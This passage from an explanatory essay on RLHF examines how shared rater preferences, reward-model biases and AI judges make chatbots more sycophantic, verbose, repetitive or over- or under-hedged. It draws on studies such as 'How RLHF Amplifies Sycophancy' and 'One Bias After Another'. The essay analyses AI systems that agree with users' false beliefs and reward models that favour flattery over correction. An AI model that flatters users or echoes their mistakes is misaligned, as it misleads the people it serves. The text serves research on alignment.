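| 11 | 69% | 37% |
| 101 | 93% | 17% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Adding raters makes the majority vote a better guide to what the typical rater prefers, so if the typical rater leans towards the worse answer, the majority becomes more reliably wrong. Hiring raters through a second company doesn't help if they share that preference. If two companies each recruit 101 such raters, both majorities choose A about 87% of the time, and the companies could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that A is better.

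A bonus of 0.5 is fairly large. It would give A 62% of the votes against an equally good answer. In two of the preference datasets described earlier, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. Even if none of that advantage was deserved, it corresponds to a bonus of only about 0.36. With this smaller bonus, A would win 54% of single votes and a majority of 101 raters about 80% of the time.

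Companies rarely collect 101 votes on one pair of answers. Instead, they pool raters' choices across thousands of pairs by training a reward model to predict them. If raters consistently give extra credit to confident-sounding answers, a reward model with enough data will learn to do the same, however noisy each choice is.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula of this kind to real ratings. Their style term was how predictable the text was to a language model, a stand-in for how familiar it would seem to a person. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, the more predictable answer tended to be rated higher for overall helpfulness. The estimated weight on predictability was 0.57 using one language model and 0.65 using another, both very unlikely to be due to chance.

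We would expect this from the research on fluency, and it suggests that many raters share a preference. But two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. If clear answers are also more predictable, some of the weight reflects quality.

### What optimisation adds

A majority vote only picks a winner. RLHF goes further, because it changes how often the chatbot gives each kind of answer. As described at the start, training rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for drifting from its starting behaviour. If *r* is the learned reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, the aim is to maximise:

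average reward − τ × drift

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If training reached this goal exactly, it would multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ) and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and A scores 0.3 more than B. If *p* is the probability that it gives A, raising *p* increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.3 and the drift penalty at a rate of τ × ln(p / (1 − p)). The penalty's rate rises with *p*, and the two rates are equal when the odds of A are exp(0.3/τ) to 1.

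If τ is 1, those odds are 1.35 to 1, so the chatbot gives A 57% of the time, exactly as often as raters chose it. If τ is 0.1, the odds are about 20 to 1, and the chatbot gives A 95% of the time. The same training would have cut A to 12% without the style bonus, and to about 13% with tastes that average to zero.

So a modest shared preference can determine whether the chatbot gives the worse answer nearly always or rarely. Real training only approximates this ideal, and the penalty of 0.1 is only an example. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A once in a thousand times, multiplying the odds by 20 would raise that to only about 2%.

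A shared preference for familiar wording could also make a chatbot repetitive. *Verbalized Sampling* shows that, among equally good answers, this preference raises each answer's starting probability to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2, an answer that was twice as common as another becomes four times as common. The paper's example is a chatbot that tells the same coffee joke five times in a row.

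However, a model's repetitive answers don't prove that its raters share a preference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that training with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model tends to favour a narrow range of answers, even when an automatic check rewards all correct answers equally.

### When does training make a chatbot more sycophantic?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same reasoning to a user with a false belief. They divide the chatbot's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. For each group, they average exp(r/τ), giving more weight to answers the starting model is more likely to write. Ideal training makes agreement with that user more common if and only if this average is higher for the agreeing answers.

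When the drift penalty is strong and training changes the model only slightly, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

Harder training can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other scores 1. Agreeing answers have the lower average reward, so gentle training makes them rarer. But with τ at 0.1, training multiplies the probability of the high-scoring answer by about 22,000 before rescaling, and agreeing answers come to dominate. A few very persuasive pieces of flattery could therefore affect the result more than many mediocre ones.

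Shapira and his co-authors also trace the reward back to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, which in the Bradley–Terry model equals the difference between the two answers' scores. If the model fits raters' choices, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average of these log-odds is above zero.

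Agreeing answers can win most of the votes without having positive average log-odds. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, yet the average log-odds are slightly below zero because the tenth pair's negative log-odds outweigh the positive log-odds of the other nine combined.

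Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

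They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answer was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The experiment supports the theory's main prediction, that optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward favours. On most of the questions, the reward favoured correction. The experiment provides less evidence about where the reward's bias comes from, since the team didn't study any raters. A reward model that can't identify the right answer might favour agreement even if its human raters didn't.

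They conjecture that raters who also wrote the question produce a more sycophantic reward, since such raters are more likely to share the mistake. This fits the finding that Chatbot Arena's users rewarded agreement with their invalid moral claims much more than crowdworkers did.

### Biases that remain in reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and high-performing. To rule out ignorance as an explanation for wrong choices, they used only questions on which each model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model did worst, but one of the recent ones reached 58%.

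All five models also penalized hedges, scoring a plain wrong answer above the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the team hedged the correct answers instead, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Hedged answers also did worse in the human preference data, but the gap was much smaller.

Length gave a different result. The researchers had a language model lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model was more likely to pick the correct solution when it was long. Several newer ones were less likely to, and sometimes picked a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

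Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing one direction from the model's internal representation of an answer. This did not work for agreement, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, which makes a preference for it hard to remove from a rater and may also make it harder to remove from a reward model.

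How much of this comes from raters is uncertain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the training data of widely used reward models and concluded that standard methods magnify subtle skews in that data. But some biases probably have another source. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions about the best, greatest and worst things. Most gave higher scores to more common words, even when the question asked for the worst. The paper suggests that reward models inherit this preference for common words from the language models they are built on, which learn from ordinary text before any training on ratings.

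Three of Fein's five models also came from one training pipeline, so a bias found in all five is weaker evidence of a universal human taste than the same bias in five separately recruited groups of raters would be.

### When raters or rules differ

In the first column of the voting table, every rater has the same taste, but raters can share a bias even when their tastes differ, as long as those tastes lean one way on balance. If half the raters give answer A a bonus of 1 and the rest don't care about style, A still wins 57% of single votes and about 92% of majority votes among 101 raters.

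*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimates such tastes in seven preference datasets, mostly leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. It uses a formula much like the one above, with many style terms and an adjustment for length. Raters generally liked direct answers and structured formatting. Most other tastes depended on the dataset. For example, jokes and informal language helped answers on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM an informal tone hurt answers more than any other feature.

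Individual raters in Community Alignment also differed, most of all in how much they preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that only 18% preferred paragraphs. If a company recruited another large group from the same population, a majority would almost certainly prefer lists again. Two companies could find opposite majorities on jokes, however, and pooling their data would then cancel part of the preference.

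These estimates measure how features of an answer are correlated with winning, but they don't establish why raters chose it. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. Some of those answers probably lost because they gave no useful information.

A company's guidelines can change either part of the formula. Telling raters to ignore tone is meant to shrink β. Telling them to look up the facts may leave β unchanged but make the quality gap easier to see. If a rater who checks the claim about meat juices sees A as worse by 2 points instead of 0.2, A wins only 18% of single votes, even with its full bonus, and almost never wins a majority among 101 raters. A preference that decides the vote when raters don't check the facts can therefore be harmless when they do.

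Guidelines can also create a shared preference. If one company tells its raters to prefer decisive answers and another tells them to reward caution, raters from the same population will record opposite preferences. A company that compares its results with another's needs to know what instructions each group received.

### When the judge isn't a person

Automatic checks can remove raters' preferences from part of the training. If a program rewards a mathematical answer only for being correct, a wrong answer gets no reward, however confident it sounds. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours bad answers, the fault lies in how developers specified the check. Automatic checks help little with advice about a quarrel, because no program can verify who was right.

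Developers sometimes grade answers to open-ended questions with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, but longer answers can still have an advantage. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a case where 90.2% of a rubric's weight went to items that an answer had to include. Longer answers met more of these items, and training made answers longer even though no reward model had learned a human preference for length.

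Using an AI judge replaces the raters' preferences with the model's. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews later evidence that AI judges also favour text they wrote and text they can easily predict. A company that collects a thousand judgments from one model gets much the same bias in each. Two companies that use the same judge will share that bias even if they have no raters in common.

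AI judges may differ from people, though, in favoring answers with hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated answers about images, and compared preferred and rejected answers of similar length. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges such as "appears to be", 1.48 times as many as the 1,794 in the rejected ones. In the human preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched, hedges were slightly more common in the rejected texts.

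After training on the AI judge's preferences, which favored hedging, a model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before across three sets of test questions.

The judge's choices may have been justified, since AI models often describe things that aren't in an image and a cautious description may be more accurate. So the team tested the effect of wording by adding hedges to 96 answers without changing their claims about the image. Three newer judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all gave the edited versions slightly higher scores. But the edits also added an opening phrase and a sentence of filler, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the hedges.

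People and AI judges also rated different answers. People mostly judged replies to written requests, where a hedge can suggest that the writer doesn't know, while one in a description of a blurry photograph may just seem careful. A fair comparison would have both groups judge the same answers with and without hedges.

AI judges given the same written principles can reward different behaviours. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three AI models rank answers according to Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, which discourage sycophancy. They then estimated how much each model's rankings rewarded particular behaviours. Google's Gemma rewarded sycophancy despite the principles, Alibaba's Qwen was close to neutral, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS penalised it.

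Combining human raters with AI judges can therefore cancel some biases and strengthen others. If people rate hedged answers lower and an AI judge rates them higher, their combined ratings could be close to neutral on hedging. If both favour longer answers, the combined ratings will too.
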